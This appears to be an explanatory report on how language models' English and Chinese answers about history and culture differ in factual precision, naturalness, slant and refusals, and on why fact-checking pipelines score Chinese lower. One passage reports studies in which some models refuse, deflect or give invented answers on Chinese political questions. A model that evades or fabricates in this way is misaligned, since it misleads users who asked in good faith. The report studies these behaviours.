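# Quality gaps between English and Chinese in cultural and historical writing by language models

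## What is compared and what quality means

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Services such as ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen run on these models and answer in English, Chinese and many other languages. In this report, "Chinese" means Mandarin written in simplified characters. If someone asks one of these services about the Song dynasty in English and then in Chinese, it writes two separate answers rather than translating one into the other. One answer may contain more errors, give less detail, read more stiffly or lean towards a different account of the same events. A quality gap is a measured difference between a model's English and Chinese outputs on the same task, using a stated measure of quality.

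A comparison needs a stated measure of quality because a text can be better on one measure and worse on another. What changed between the two runs also matters, since switching languages in a chat window usually changes more than one thing, and published comparisons differ in what they hold constant.

### How one model comes to write in two languages

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens for a language model to work on. Tokens are words, parts of words or single characters, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a guide to the models of the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a common method called byte pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants (151,643 tokens for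 Qwen). The most frequent pairs depend on the text used to build the tokenizer, so one built mainly on English ends up with tokens for whole English words and for fragments of Chinese characters.

Some tokenizers can need far more tokens for Chinese than for English. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, ran 1,997 news sentences and their professional translations through three tokenizers. Meta's original LLaMA 7B needed an average of 30.5 tokens per sentence in English and 61.4 in Chinese, and almost half of the Chinese tokens were single bytes. Qwen2.5-7B needed 26.6 and 27.2. Which language needs more tokens depends on the tokenizer. *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that, on the same 23 texts, Chinese needed 15% more tokens than English with a tokenizer from the GPT family and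 about 8% fewer with that of the Chinese model GLM. Vocabularies have also grown. In *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a sample of Chinese text used about 6,500 different tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary and about 42,000 from that of Kimi K2, a recent Chinese model. A high token count raises the price of an answer and uses up any length limit sooner, but it does not by itself make an essay wrong.

Before pretraining a language model, developers collect text from across the internet, clean it, and filter out duplicates and harmful material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). English usually makes up the largest share of this text. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in the text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to bring its predictions closer to the real tokens. English and Chinese documents go through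 the same process. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example requests with good answers and on ratings of answers. Post-training shapes how long and how cautious the model's answers are, and what it declines to write.

The same model, with one set of weights, produces both the English and the Chinese answers. A fact that appeared only in Chinese documents can therefore surface in an English answer, and English habits of phrasing can surface in a Chinese one, though neither is certain. The model generates each token based on the tokens before it rather than looking facts up in a language-neutral table, and a question in Chinese most resembles the Chinese documents in the corpus.

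### Four variables that are easy to confuse

Two answers about history can differ in the language of the prompt, the language of the answer, the culture written about and the model developer's country. For each of these factors, the table describes a hypothetical study that changes only that factor.

| Variable | What the study compares | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | A question about China in English and in Chinese, both answered in English | Whether the model writes worse Chinese than English |
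| Answer language | One English question, answered once in English and once in Chinese | What a user who asks in Chinese would receive |
| Culture written about | Chinese and American history, both in English | Whether a Chinese prompt would bring out more about China |
| Developer's country | A Chinese and an American model, both in English | Whether either model changes when the user switches to Chinese |

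The prompt and the answer are ordinarily in the same language. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* explains that Claude infers the answer language from the conversation. The two languages can also differ by accident. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models. Meta's Llama 2 sometimes replied to Chinese prompts in English, and they had to translate those replies before comparing them.

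In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) varied the two languages separately, asking five models 68 questions in English or Norwegian and requesting answers in either language. Answers averaged 428 words when both prompt and answer were in English, 345 when both were in Norwegian, 268 when a Norwegian prompt requested an English answer, and 204 when an English prompt requested a Norwegian answer. A study with only the two matched conditions would have found the modest drop from 428 to 345 and missed the much larger effect of mixing languages. The study is relevant here for its design. Its figures should not be applied to Chinese, and a length limit cut off some answers in mid-sentence, mostly Norwegian ones.

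Comparisons also need to separate the language of a question from the culture it concerns. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses everyday questions about China and the United States from BLEnD, an existing benchmark, with GPT-4o supplying the missing translations so that each set can be asked in both languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in Chinese on the questions about China and better in English on those about the United States. Testing questions about only one country would have made one language look better overall. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison between culture-specific questions, which require knowledge of one region's history, customs or institutions, and culture-agnostic questions, which do not. This makes it possible to distinguish poor Chinese from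 a lack of knowledge about China.

The developer's country is the least clear-cut of the four. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that it combines the regulatory environment with training data, model design and post-training choices, so a difference between Chinese and American models does not show which of these produced it. Some comparisons also vary the prompt language. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, found that prompt language and developer's region each shift how favourably models describe political figures. They then compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. This comparison resembles what users in the two countries see, but on its own it cannot separate the effect of language from that of origin.

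### What counts as quality

Factual precision is the easiest dimension to define. A grader splits a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every one against a reference source:

factual precision = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts

Suppose an English essay contains 40 atomic facts, of which the reference supports 36, and a Chinese one contains 20, of which it supports 19. The Chinese essay has higher precision, 95% against 90%, but roughly half the information. The number of correct facts therefore has to be measured separately from precision, because otherwise a model could score well by writing little. Both can be scored against a reference work, but a statement marked "unsupported" may be either false or not covered by that work.

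Naturalness is how closely the wording and grammar of a model's output match those of native writers. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) measures it in English, French and Chinese, with one score for vocabulary and another for sentence structure. Both scores compare the output with a collection of human writing instead of a reference work. Because they describe many texts at once, they cannot show whether a single essay sounds translated.

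A text is also written for an assumed reader, which affects which customs it explains and where its comparisons come from. This cultural framing can change while every fact stays correct. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked models for everyday advice in six languages, with no cultural cues in the questions. They translated all the answers into English and had an LLM judge, a language model used to grade another model's output, assign each answer to a culture. The judge could usually match the answer to the culture of the original language. Such labels rest on a person's or a model's judgement, because no reference work can confirm them.

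Slant is a systematic lean towards one party's account, through wording, selection or omission. Buyl and colleagues looked for it in two steps. They first asked a model simply to describe a political figure, then showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from very negative to very positive. The first step has the strength of resembling normal use. The second relies on how the model interprets text in each language, so a difference in scores between languages could in principle come from that interpretation rather than the descriptions.

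The last dimension is refusal or omission, and only outright refusals are easy to count. Pan and Xu identified refusals by typical phrases in replies of under 100 characters. They also looked for "completely inaccurate" answers, which missed the key components of a correct reply. Some of these disputed the question, some left out the central point and some made things up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. A count of refusals would miss all of these answers, and it can also include replies that are not refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) counted some replies as refusals because the model had said that it did not know the person. Comparing languages adds a complication, because in tests by Liu and colleagues non-compliance shifted in Chinese from open refusal towards deflection. Scoring omissions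 requires a judgement about what a complete answer contains, although checking replies against that list is then mechanical.

### One request, followed from prompt to grade

Take a user who wants 600 words on the imperial examination system, the written tests by which Chinese dynasties chose officials until the Qing court abolished them in 1905. Benchmarks such as ProHist-Bench test models on Chinese history with set questions. An essay leaves the model far more freedom, and a gap between the English and Chinese versions could arise at any of these points:

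1. The request itself. Chinese writers count characters, not words, and 600 characters hold less than 600 English words. A user who types "600字" has ordered a shorter essay, and its lower number of facts would then reflect the order and not the model.
2. The service around the model. A provider may add hidden instructions or screen requests and answers with a filter, and such a layer may behave differently in the two languages. The same model downloaded and run elsewhere may lack it.
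3. The tokenizer. If Chinese takes more tokens, a cap on output cuts the Chinese essay off earlier.
4. The facts that come up. English documents may dwell on what European visitors made of the examinations, Chinese ones on degrees, quotas and famous candidates. The prompt language could steer the model towards either stock, and the smaller stock could leave more room for invention.
5. The wording. The Chinese essay can use the historical terms directly, while the English one has to spend words on explaining a *jinshi*, the holder of the highest degree. Against that, the Chinese sentences may follow English patterns.
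6. The habits from post-training. These could make one version longer, more cautious or more inclined to praise. One essay might present the examinations as an early meritocracy and the other as a means by which emperors controlled thought. Both accounts exist in both languages, so what would count as slant is a lean that recurs over many essays. Outright refusal is unlikely on this subject and much more plausible on the politics of the last hundred years.
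7. The grading. The grader may split Chinese sentences into atomic facts less finely, or check both essays against an English encyclopedia. Some histories date the system to the Sui dynasty, around the year 600, and others to the Tang, so a defensible sentence can fail against the wrong book. An LLM judge may also be stricter in one language than in the other.

Only points 4 to 6 concern the model itself. A researcher who sees only the two final grades cannot tell at which of the points the difference arose.

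### Chinese is not a small language

Much of the research on language gaps concerns languages with little digital text, such as Swahili or Telugu, and its results transfer poorly to Chinese. Zhang and colleagues sort 13 languages into four levels by available resources, with Chinese in the highest and Telugu and Nepali in the lowest. On culture-agnostic questions, the average model's ability, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.44 below its English level in Chinese and 1.22 below in the lowest group. At those levels, a model that answers a question correctly half the time in English would do so about 39% of the time in Chinese and 23% in Telugu or Nepali. Kannekanti and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5 used 182 tokens per Telugu sentence, nearly seven times as many as in English, while Chinese took almost the same number as English.

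For the strongest models, the gap on translated exams has nearly closed. Anthropic publishes each model's scores in other languages as a percentage of its English score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many school and university subjects. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 97.1% in Chinese and 89.8% in Swahili, and the highest scores in the current table are 99.6% and 99.2%. The gap is larger for small models. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that, on a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 77.5% in English and 76.5% in Chinese, while the much smaller GPT-5-nano scored 66.3% and 48.7%.

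These exams were translated from English and do not require writing a paragraph. Their results make it unlikely that a leading model fails at the Chinese essay because it cannot handle Chinese, though poor language ability could still explain a weaker model's poor essay in Telugu. The exams do not test whether the model has the right dates for the Ming examinations, or from whose perspective it tells history.

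## Factual accuracy of long texts written in English and in Chinese

Unlike a multiple-choice exam, a 600-word text about a historical event has no answer key, and two correct versions may have few facts in common. Many researchers who measure the accuracy of such texts use FActScore, which splits a text into small claims and checks each one against a reference work. Chinese texts usually score lower than English ones. Part of the difference comes from the texts themselves, but a large part comes from the checking.

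### How FActScore works

Yih, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, in *FACTSCORE*, introduced the method in 2023 for English biographies. It has four steps:

1. Generate. The researcher gives a model an open request, such as "Tell me a biography of Zheng He", the Ming admiral.
2. Split. A second language model breaks the answer into atomic facts. "Zheng He, who was born in Yunnan, led seven voyages between 1405 and 1433" becomes three: his birthplace, the number of voyages and their dates.
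3. Retrieve. A search program picks the passages of a reference work, usually Wikipedia, that best match each fact.
4. Verify. A language model compares each fact with its passages and labels it "supported" or "not supported".

The score of one text is its factual precision, and the model's score is the average over all N of its texts:

FActScore = (1 / N) × Σ (supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts)

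In the original study, human checkers gave ChatGPT 58%, and the automated version had an error rate below 2%. That validation covered English only.

An invented example shows how the score can mislead when comparing languages. A model writes about the same battle in English and in Chinese. The English answer contains 30 atomic facts, of which the reference supports 18, so its precision is 18/30 = 0.60. The Chinese answer contains 25, of which the reference supports 10, so its precision is 10/25 = 0.40. Now suppose that 5 of the 15 unsupported Chinese facts are true but missing from the Chinese reference article. The real precision is then 15/25 = 0.60, the same as the English score. The Chinese answer still has fewer correct facts, 15 against 18, because it contains fewer facts overall. The English article may also leave out true facts, in which case the English score is too low as well.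 Incomplete references therefore create a false gap only to the extent that the reference in one language is less complete than the reference in the other.

### Rivers, disasters and car models

*The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) is the newest comparison of long English and Chinese answers from the same models. Its dataset, RiDiC, contains 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. Each group has three popularity tiers, based on how many views each item's English Wikipedia article received in 2024. Each tier accounts for a third of the group's views, so the top tier is small. For disasters, it has 20 items, including the eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD, while the bottom tier has 888, including the 1977 Vrancea earthquake in Romania.

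Two small models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote about these items. They wrote in English about all 3,000 and in Chinese about the 720 rivers, 723 disasters and 395 cars that had a Chinese Wikipedia article. The table gives total factual precision, measured against the item's Wikipedia article in the same language as the text.

| Subject | Llama, English | Llama, Chinese | Qwen, English | Qwen, Chinese | GPT-5, English | GPT-5, Chinese |
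|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Disasters | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Cars | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

Every model scored lower in Chinese on every subject. Total scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.67 in English and from 0.21 to 0.42 in Chinese. GPT-5 was the most accurate model in both languages and had the widest gaps between them. Even Qwen, which is made by a Chinese company, scored 9 to 17 points lower in Chinese.

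The missing Chinese articles do not explain this. Items in the upper two tiers make up a slightly larger share of the Chinese disaster set than of the English one, which should have raised the Chinese scores a little. However, the tiers reflect the interests of English readers. For disasters, the correlation between English and Chinese page views is only 0.16, so an event that is famous in English may be obscure in Chinese.

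A more serious difficulty is that the switch to Chinese changed the reference and the checking model as well as the language of the answers. The reference for the Chinese answers was Chinese Wikipedia, and Qwen2.5-7B split and verified them, while Llama-3.1-8B did this for the English answers.

### The disaster results

Disasters are the closest of the three subjects to history, because an answer about an earthquake has to give dates, places, a sequence of events and the consequences. GPT-5's English answers contained 25 atomic facts on average and its Chinese answers 22. Multiplying these counts by the precision scores gives about 17 supported facts in English and 9 in Chinese. The Chinese answers had fewer supported facts mostly because their precision was lower, and only slightly because they were shorter. GPT-5 also scored lower in Chinese on events in Asia, Australia and Oceania, with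 0.47 compared with 0.69 in English.

| Disasters | Llama, English | Llama, Chinese | Qwen, English | Qwen, Chinese | GPT-5, English | GPT-5, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most viewed | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Middle tier | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Least viewed | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| All, with search results added to the reference | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

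On the best-known disasters (top row), GPT-5 is well ahead of the two small models in English, but in Chinese all three score between 0.45 and 0.48, and GPT-5 is no better than Qwen. It is hard to believe that GPT-5 is no more reliable on Vesuvius in Chinese than a model that fits on a home computer. If the low Chinese scores came from a lack of knowledge, the gap between English and Chinese should also be narrow for famous events and wide for obscure ones. For GPT-5 it is 43 points in the top tier and 24 in the bottom one. Twenty events are a small sample, but the middle tier looks much the same. A limit in the measurement would produce this pattern. If the checker cannot confirm more than about half of any Chinese text, a better model cannot score higher.

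Braslavski and colleagues repeated the check with a larger reference, adding the ten pages that Wikipedia's search returned for each item, and the results point to the same conclusion. An English example shows why the extra pages can help. GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength and that it brought heavy rain, local flooding and gusty winds. The storm's own article supported only the gusty winds. The search results supported the rain and flooding, and pages linking to the article supported the claim that the storm never reached hurricane strength.

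Across all disasters, the additional pages raised the two small models' English scores and lowered GPT-5's from 0.66 to 0.63. In Chinese, they cut every model's score by half or more, and GPT-5's fell from 0.40 to 0.18. The drop must come from the checking, because the answers were the same and a fact supported by one article is still supported after ten more are added.

The likely cause is the retrieval step. The checker receives only the five paragraphs that rank highest for each fact. These are all about the right event when the reference contains a single article, but when it contains eleven, paragraphs about other earthquakes can take some of the five places. The English scores for the best-known disasters also fell (GPT-5's from 0.88 to 0.76), but the Chinese scores fell much more, and Braslavski and colleagues suspect that the program ranks Chinese passages less well.

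### Earlier studies of biographies

Two studies from 2024 tested older models, but their designs separate some factors that RiDiC does not. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write biographies in nine languages of the people who led each country in 2015. They had GPT-3.5 translate all the answers into English and checked them against English Wikipedia, so every answer was checked in the same language against the same reference. GPT-4 scored 0.615 in English and 0.487 in Chinese. English biographies also contained more correct facts than those in any other language, even where precision was similar.

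The same study includes a direct test of how much a less detailed reference distorts the score. Human checkers had already marked English biographies of 157 people. Shafayat and colleagues marked the same biographies again with the automated method, replacing the English Wikipedia article with one from another language, translated into English, so that only the reference changed. The error was close to zero with the English article, small with French, Spanish or German articles, and clearly larger with Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Bengali ones. It fell linearly as the articles got longer. Even for 100 people chosen for their long Chinese articles, the Chinese articles averaged about 2,900 words after translation, compared with 4,900 for the English ones. Combining the articles from all eight other languages brought the error back to almost zero. The error therefore depends on how much the reference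 covers, whatever its original language.

Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) found a similar result in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, a study of false statements that models present as fact. Six open models wrote biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages. Five languages with plenty of online text, including Chinese, had an average accuracy score of 69.3% when the researchers translated the answers and checked them against English Wikipedia, but 58.5% when they used each language's own Wikipedia. English scored 71.8% and 70.3% in the same two runs, so the gap grew from 2.5 points to almost 12. Not all of this growth is due to the change of reference, because the checker also had to work in the other languages in the second run. Chinese and Japanese fell behind the rest of their group only in that run.

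### Why Chinese answers score lower

Three possible explanations are that the Chinese reference contains less information, that the checker makes more mistakes in Chinese, or that the models actually make more factual errors in Chinese.

The evidence is strongest for the thin reference, because swapping the articles produced an error without any change in the text. This explanation also fits the results of *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), which used native speakers of Spanish, Arabic and Bengali as annotators. The same biographies scored about 3 points higher on average when the annotators could use all of their language's Wikipedia instead of one article. Vu and colleagues call the knowledge source the ceiling of the evaluation. Unlike the human annotators, the automatic Chinese checker in RiDiC did worse with a larger reference.

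RiDiC also contains evidence that the Chinese checker is weaker. Braslavski and colleagues took facts that people had already checked in English, translated both the facts and the reference pages into Chinese, and ran their Chinese pipeline on them. The pipeline gave the facts an accuracy score of 53.9%, compared with 61.7% from the human checkers. Because the English reference pages were translated in full, the 7.8-point difference must come from the checker or the translation, not from missing content. Subtracting it from the gaps in RiDiC gives only a rough estimate, since the test used biographies and the English checker also makes mistakes. The small models' gaps on rivers would shrink from 9 or 10 points to 1 or 2, and GPT-5's gap on disasters would shrink from 26 to about 18.

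Stronger models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *MedFact* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro found errors in Chinese medical texts and in their English translations. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors it flagged that were real with the share of real errors it found, was 0.62 in Chinese and 0.67 in English. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with human raters on short answers, about 50 per language. The judge marked Chinese answers 11.3 points lower than the human raters did and English answers no lower.

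A weak checker can also make scores too high by accepting false statements. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) made statements false by swapping in a random subject, then showed them to models. Llama-3.1-8B rejected 70% of these statements in English but only 25% in Korean. A checker like that would raise the scores of Korean texts. *SWORD* did not test Chinese, and in RiDiC the measured error lowered the Chinese scores.

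Retrieval need not be the weak point either. Vu and colleagues translated one set of English passages into other languages and tested whether a multilingual search program could find the passages that the original English program had chosen. It found 67.7% of them in English and 64.5% in Chinese, a much smaller gap than the drop in RiDiC. However, the two studies used different search programs and different collections. Vu and colleagues searched the same content in every language, while RiDiC's Chinese pages were limited to those available on Chinese Wikipedia.

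Testing whether the models themselves make more errors in Chinese requires holding the other two factors constant. *Multi-FAct* comes closest to doing this, and there GPT-4 was still 13 points worse in Chinese. Translation accounts for some of that gap. To test its effect, Shafayat and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the human-checked English biographies into Chinese and GPT-3.5 translate them back. The automated score was then 4 points below the human score, while for the original English texts it was about 1 point above. Translation therefore created an apparent gap of 5 points with no difference in content, which leaves perhaps 7 or 8 points for GPT-4 itself. With Google Translate, the Chinese error was about twice as large. The newer GPT-4o scored 0.58 in English and 0.53 in Chinese, a gap no larger than the 5 points created by translation.

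Other models of that time did far worse. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 0.62 in English and 0.19 in Chinese, yet 0.54 in Swahili, which has only a tiny fraction as much online text as Chinese. The model also scored poorly in Korean, Arabic and Bengali. All four weak languages use a non-Latin script, in which a foreign leader's name looks nothing like its English form. These models may have learned the facts but failed to connect the Chinese name with the right person. This is an inference from the scores that *Multi-FAct* does not test, but it would also explain why GPT-4's scores varied much more between biographies in Chinese (standard deviation 0.23) than in English (0.09).

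A different method supports the view that the models' own deficit is modest. In ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, the researchers estimated what share of a model's tokens is hallucinated in 30 languages, and corrected for the errors of their detector in each:

hallucination rate = (P × H) / (R × N)

Here H is the number of tokens the detector flags, and N is the number the model wrote. P is the detector's precision, the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and R is its recall, the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags. If a detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens with P = 0.6 and R = 0.5, the estimate is (0.6 × 100)/(0.5 × 1,000), or 12%. For Chinese and four other languages, the researchers could check these corrections against labels from human annotators. They also drew each question from a Wikipedia article that contained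 the answer, which they confirmed for 98% of a sample, so missing content mattered much less than in RiDiC.

After both corrections, hallucination rates showed no connection with how much text a language has online. The lowest rate was about 6%, in Sindhi, and the highest was about 17%, in Hebrew. The models wrote longer answers in languages with more text, so they produced more hallucinated tokens in total. This result calls for caution because all eleven models were small, each language had its own questions, and a model that avoids hard details gets a low rate. Still, accuracy does not seem to simply follow the amount of training text.

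These results suggest that much of the measured gap between English and Chinese comes from thin references and weaker checking, and that the real gap in precision was already small for some models in 2024. The gap in the number of correct facts is better established, because poor references and poor checkers don't make answers shorter. It is still unclear how much of the measured gap in precision is real for GPT-5. Translating its Chinese answers about disasters into English and checking them against the English articles would help considerably to answer this, but no one appears to have published such a test.

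### Chinese benchmarks for long answers

Another option when an encyclopedia covers too little is to let the checker search the web. Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *MAD-Fact* and also built LongHalluQA, a set of 2,746 Chinese questions that call for long answers, on subjects including Chinese culture, the natural sciences and the social sciences. They started from existing sets of short questions. For each question, a model collected background material from the web, turned it into related sub-questions and merged these with the original. Two reviewers then removed faulty items. Answers to the new questions were on average 9.4 times as long as answers to the old ones.

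Their checker consists of three copies of a model assigned different roles, such as critic or news author. Each copy judges every claim, and may search the web, then judges again after seeing the others' conclusions, and the majority verdict is used. On 125 Chinese claims with known labels, the checker was about as accurate as on comparable English sets. Its F1 score was 0.85 for true claims and 0.70 for false ones, compared with 0.88 and 0.67 on the English set FacToolQA. A checker with a good search tool therefore does not have to be much worse in Chinese than in English.

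Ning and colleagues also measured how much of the expected content an answer contains, which FActScore does not measure. For each question, they merged the claims from three strong models' answers into a reference answer, giving more weight to claims that more than one model had made. Recall is the weighted share of this reference answer that the tested answer covers. A claim that all three models miss does not count toward recall, even if a historian might consider it important.

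Nine models answered 250 Chinese questions from LongHalluQA and 250 English questions from LongFact. Average precision was 0.85 in English and 0.79 in Chinese, a much smaller difference than in RiDiC. GPT-4-Turbo had a precision of 0.88 in English and 0.81 in Chinese, and a recall of 0.45 and 0.35. In the ranking that combines precision and recall, it came first in English and fifth in Chinese. Alibaba's QwQ-32B had a precision of 0.76 in both languages but higher recall in Chinese, where it ranked first. Because the two sets contain different questions, comparing a model's scores on them does not isolate the effect of language. Still, long Chinese answers can reach a precision of about 0.8 when the checker can consult more than one encyclopedia article.

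### What is missing

No published study appears to have had historians grade the same model's essays on the same subject in English and in Chinese. Among the closest work, *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), which introduced ProHist-Bench, compares models on research tasks about the imperial examinations but does not compare languages. For *CaLMQA* (2024), native speakers ranked long answers to questions about their own cultures and to questions with no cultural content, but only in English, German, Hindi, Fijian and Kirundi. Historians would notice problems that counting atomic facts cannot detect, such as a wrong cause, a missing turning point or a legend told as fact. Shafayat and colleagues also point out that the method gives "attended MIT" and "attended a renowned university" the same credit.

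GPT-5, released in 2025, is the most recent model with published factual accuracy scores for long texts in both English and Chinese, so the size of the gap in the models people use at the end of 2026 is unknown.

Some facts can be checked without a language model. Braslavski and colleagues used a simple search pattern to extract river lengths from the English answers and compared them with Wikidata, a database of structured facts. GPT-5's typical error was 51 km for the best-known rivers and 99 km for the least known. Dates, reigns and death tolls could be checked the same way in English and Chinese, using one set of correct values for both. The results would still depend on the source of those values. For the Chicago River, Wikidata gave a length of 1.6 miles and Wikipedia gave 156.

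## Whether Chinese culture is better known in Chinese or in English

Most of the long answers in the previous section were about rivers, disasters and political leaders around the world. Chinese history and customs are different because, although models generally handle English better than Chinese, much of what people have written about China is in Chinese. A model's accuracy on questions about China reflects both influences, so it doesn't measure either one separately.

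Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two by testing 79 models in English and 13 other languages. The models did worse in Chinese than in English on general questions, but better in Chinese on questions about China. It is unclear how much of that advantage comes from better access to knowledge, because translating a question may also change it. The test used only multiple choice, and studies with short answers and free writing have more mixed results.

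### Two kinds of question in two languages

The 2,058 general, culture-agnostic questions come from Global-MMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam, and every model answered them in English and in the other languages. The culture-specific questions differ by country. For China, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 from CMMLU, a test written in Chinese, and native speakers confirmed that each one required local knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 translated these questions into English. Annotators rated the translations from 1 to 3, and only those with the top rating stayed in the test. The translation had lost or distorted something important in 2.4% of the Chinese questions.

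The researchers took an open model's answer to be the option it assigned the highest probability, without having it write a reply. The commercial models wrote replies, from which the researchers extracted the chosen option. No model could reason before answering, as many do in normal use. The researchers excluded models that scored 35% or less on any set, because guessing among four options already gives 25%.

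### The Rasch model and the three gaps

Raw percentages are hard to compare between the two kinds of question, because one set may simply be harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for tests taken by people. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the ability of the model taking the test and b is the difficulty of the question. The probability is 50% if the two are equal, 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

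For each local language, a model has four abilities, one for each combination of question type and language. Each question has one difficulty, shared by both languages. A computer adjusts the abilities and difficulties until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded answers as well as possible. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so the researchers set the average difficulty to zero.

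The logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(P / (1 − P)), equals θ − b. When the same question appears in Chinese and in English, subtracting one value from the other removes b and leaves only the difference between the two abilities. The three gaps for Chinese are differences of this kind:

proficiency gap = θ(culture-agnostic, Chinese) − θ(culture-agnostic, English)

net gap = θ(culture-specific, Chinese) − θ(culture-specific, English)

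knowledge-access gap = net gap − proficiency gap

A positive value favours Chinese. The proficiency gap measures how much worse a model performs in Chinese than in English when the subject has nothing to do with China. Subtracting it from the net gap should leave the part due to knowledge being easier to reach in one language. This assumes that working in Chinese lowers performance equally on both kinds of question, although a long science problem and a short question about a festival may not require the same command of Chinese.

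For Chinese, the average proficiency gap was −0.44 and the average net gap was +0.48. The knowledge-access gap is therefore 0.48 − (−0.44) = +0.92. The table converts these averages into probabilities for two questions that a model answers correctly 50% and 80% of the time in English.

| Gap | Average for Chinese | Chance in Chinese, if 50% in English | Chance in Chinese, if 80% in English |
|---|---|---|---|
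| Proficiency | −0.44 | 39% | 72% |
| Net | +0.48 | 62% | 87% |
| Knowledge access | +0.92 | 72% | 91% |

The first two rows describe results that a user could observe. The last row is hypothetical and shows how a model would do on questions about China if it handled Chinese as well as English. The net gap is more relevant to someone choosing which language to use today. The knowledge-access gap matters more to developers, since it suggests how much the answers could improve if the model's Chinese got better.

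The knowledge-access gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language, but the proficiency gap averaged −0.79 across all of them and was never positive. Zhang and colleagues call the advantage "masked" because, in most languages, the models' poor command of the language outweighed it or cancelled it out, leaving a net gap that was negative or close to zero. Chinese had the highest average net gap, followed by French with +0.42. The Chinese figures are also among the most reliable, since the Japanese and Polish ones are based on only 73 and 75 culture-specific questions.

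### What makes the gaps larger or smaller

The proficiency gap depends strongly on how much digital text and other resources a language has. Across the 13 languages, resource level correlates with the proficiency gap at 0.84 and with the net gap at 0.69. The average net gap rises from −0.27 in the group with the fewest resources to +0.22 in the group that includes Chinese. The knowledge-access gap shows no such trend (r = −0.30) and lies between 0.68 and 0.95 in all four groups.

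Larger models tend to have higher net gaps. The gap rises steeply with size in Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, gently in Gemma 3 and hardly at all in Qwen 3. The knowledge-access gap also grows with size overall, but less steadily, and in Qwen 3.5 it peaks at around 9 billion weights. The four commercial models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, have some of the smallest proficiency gaps, and they answered the culture-specific questions better in most local languages than in English. This fits the near-equal scores of leading models on translated exams. When a model loses little by working in Chinese, its score directly reflects any advantage Chinese has on Chinese subjects.

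The developer's region makes a large difference. The study compares six models built in China with the others. The proficiency gaps below are the net gap minus the knowledge-access gap.

| Models tested in Chinese | Proficiency gap | Net gap | Knowledge-access gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in China | −0.37 | +1.07 | +1.44 |
| Built elsewhere | −0.46 | +0.28 | +0.74 |

If a China-built model gets a question about China right half the time in English, it would get it right about 74% of the time in Chinese. For a model from elsewhere, the figure would be about 57%. Surprisingly, general ability in Chinese explains little of this difference, nearly all of which appears on questions about China. On general questions, China-built models do worse in Chinese than in English by almost as much as other models do. A similar pattern holds for models from the United Arab Emirates in Arabic (a net gap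 of +0.82, compared with −0.12 for other models) and, more weakly, for French models in French (+0.70, compared with +0.38).

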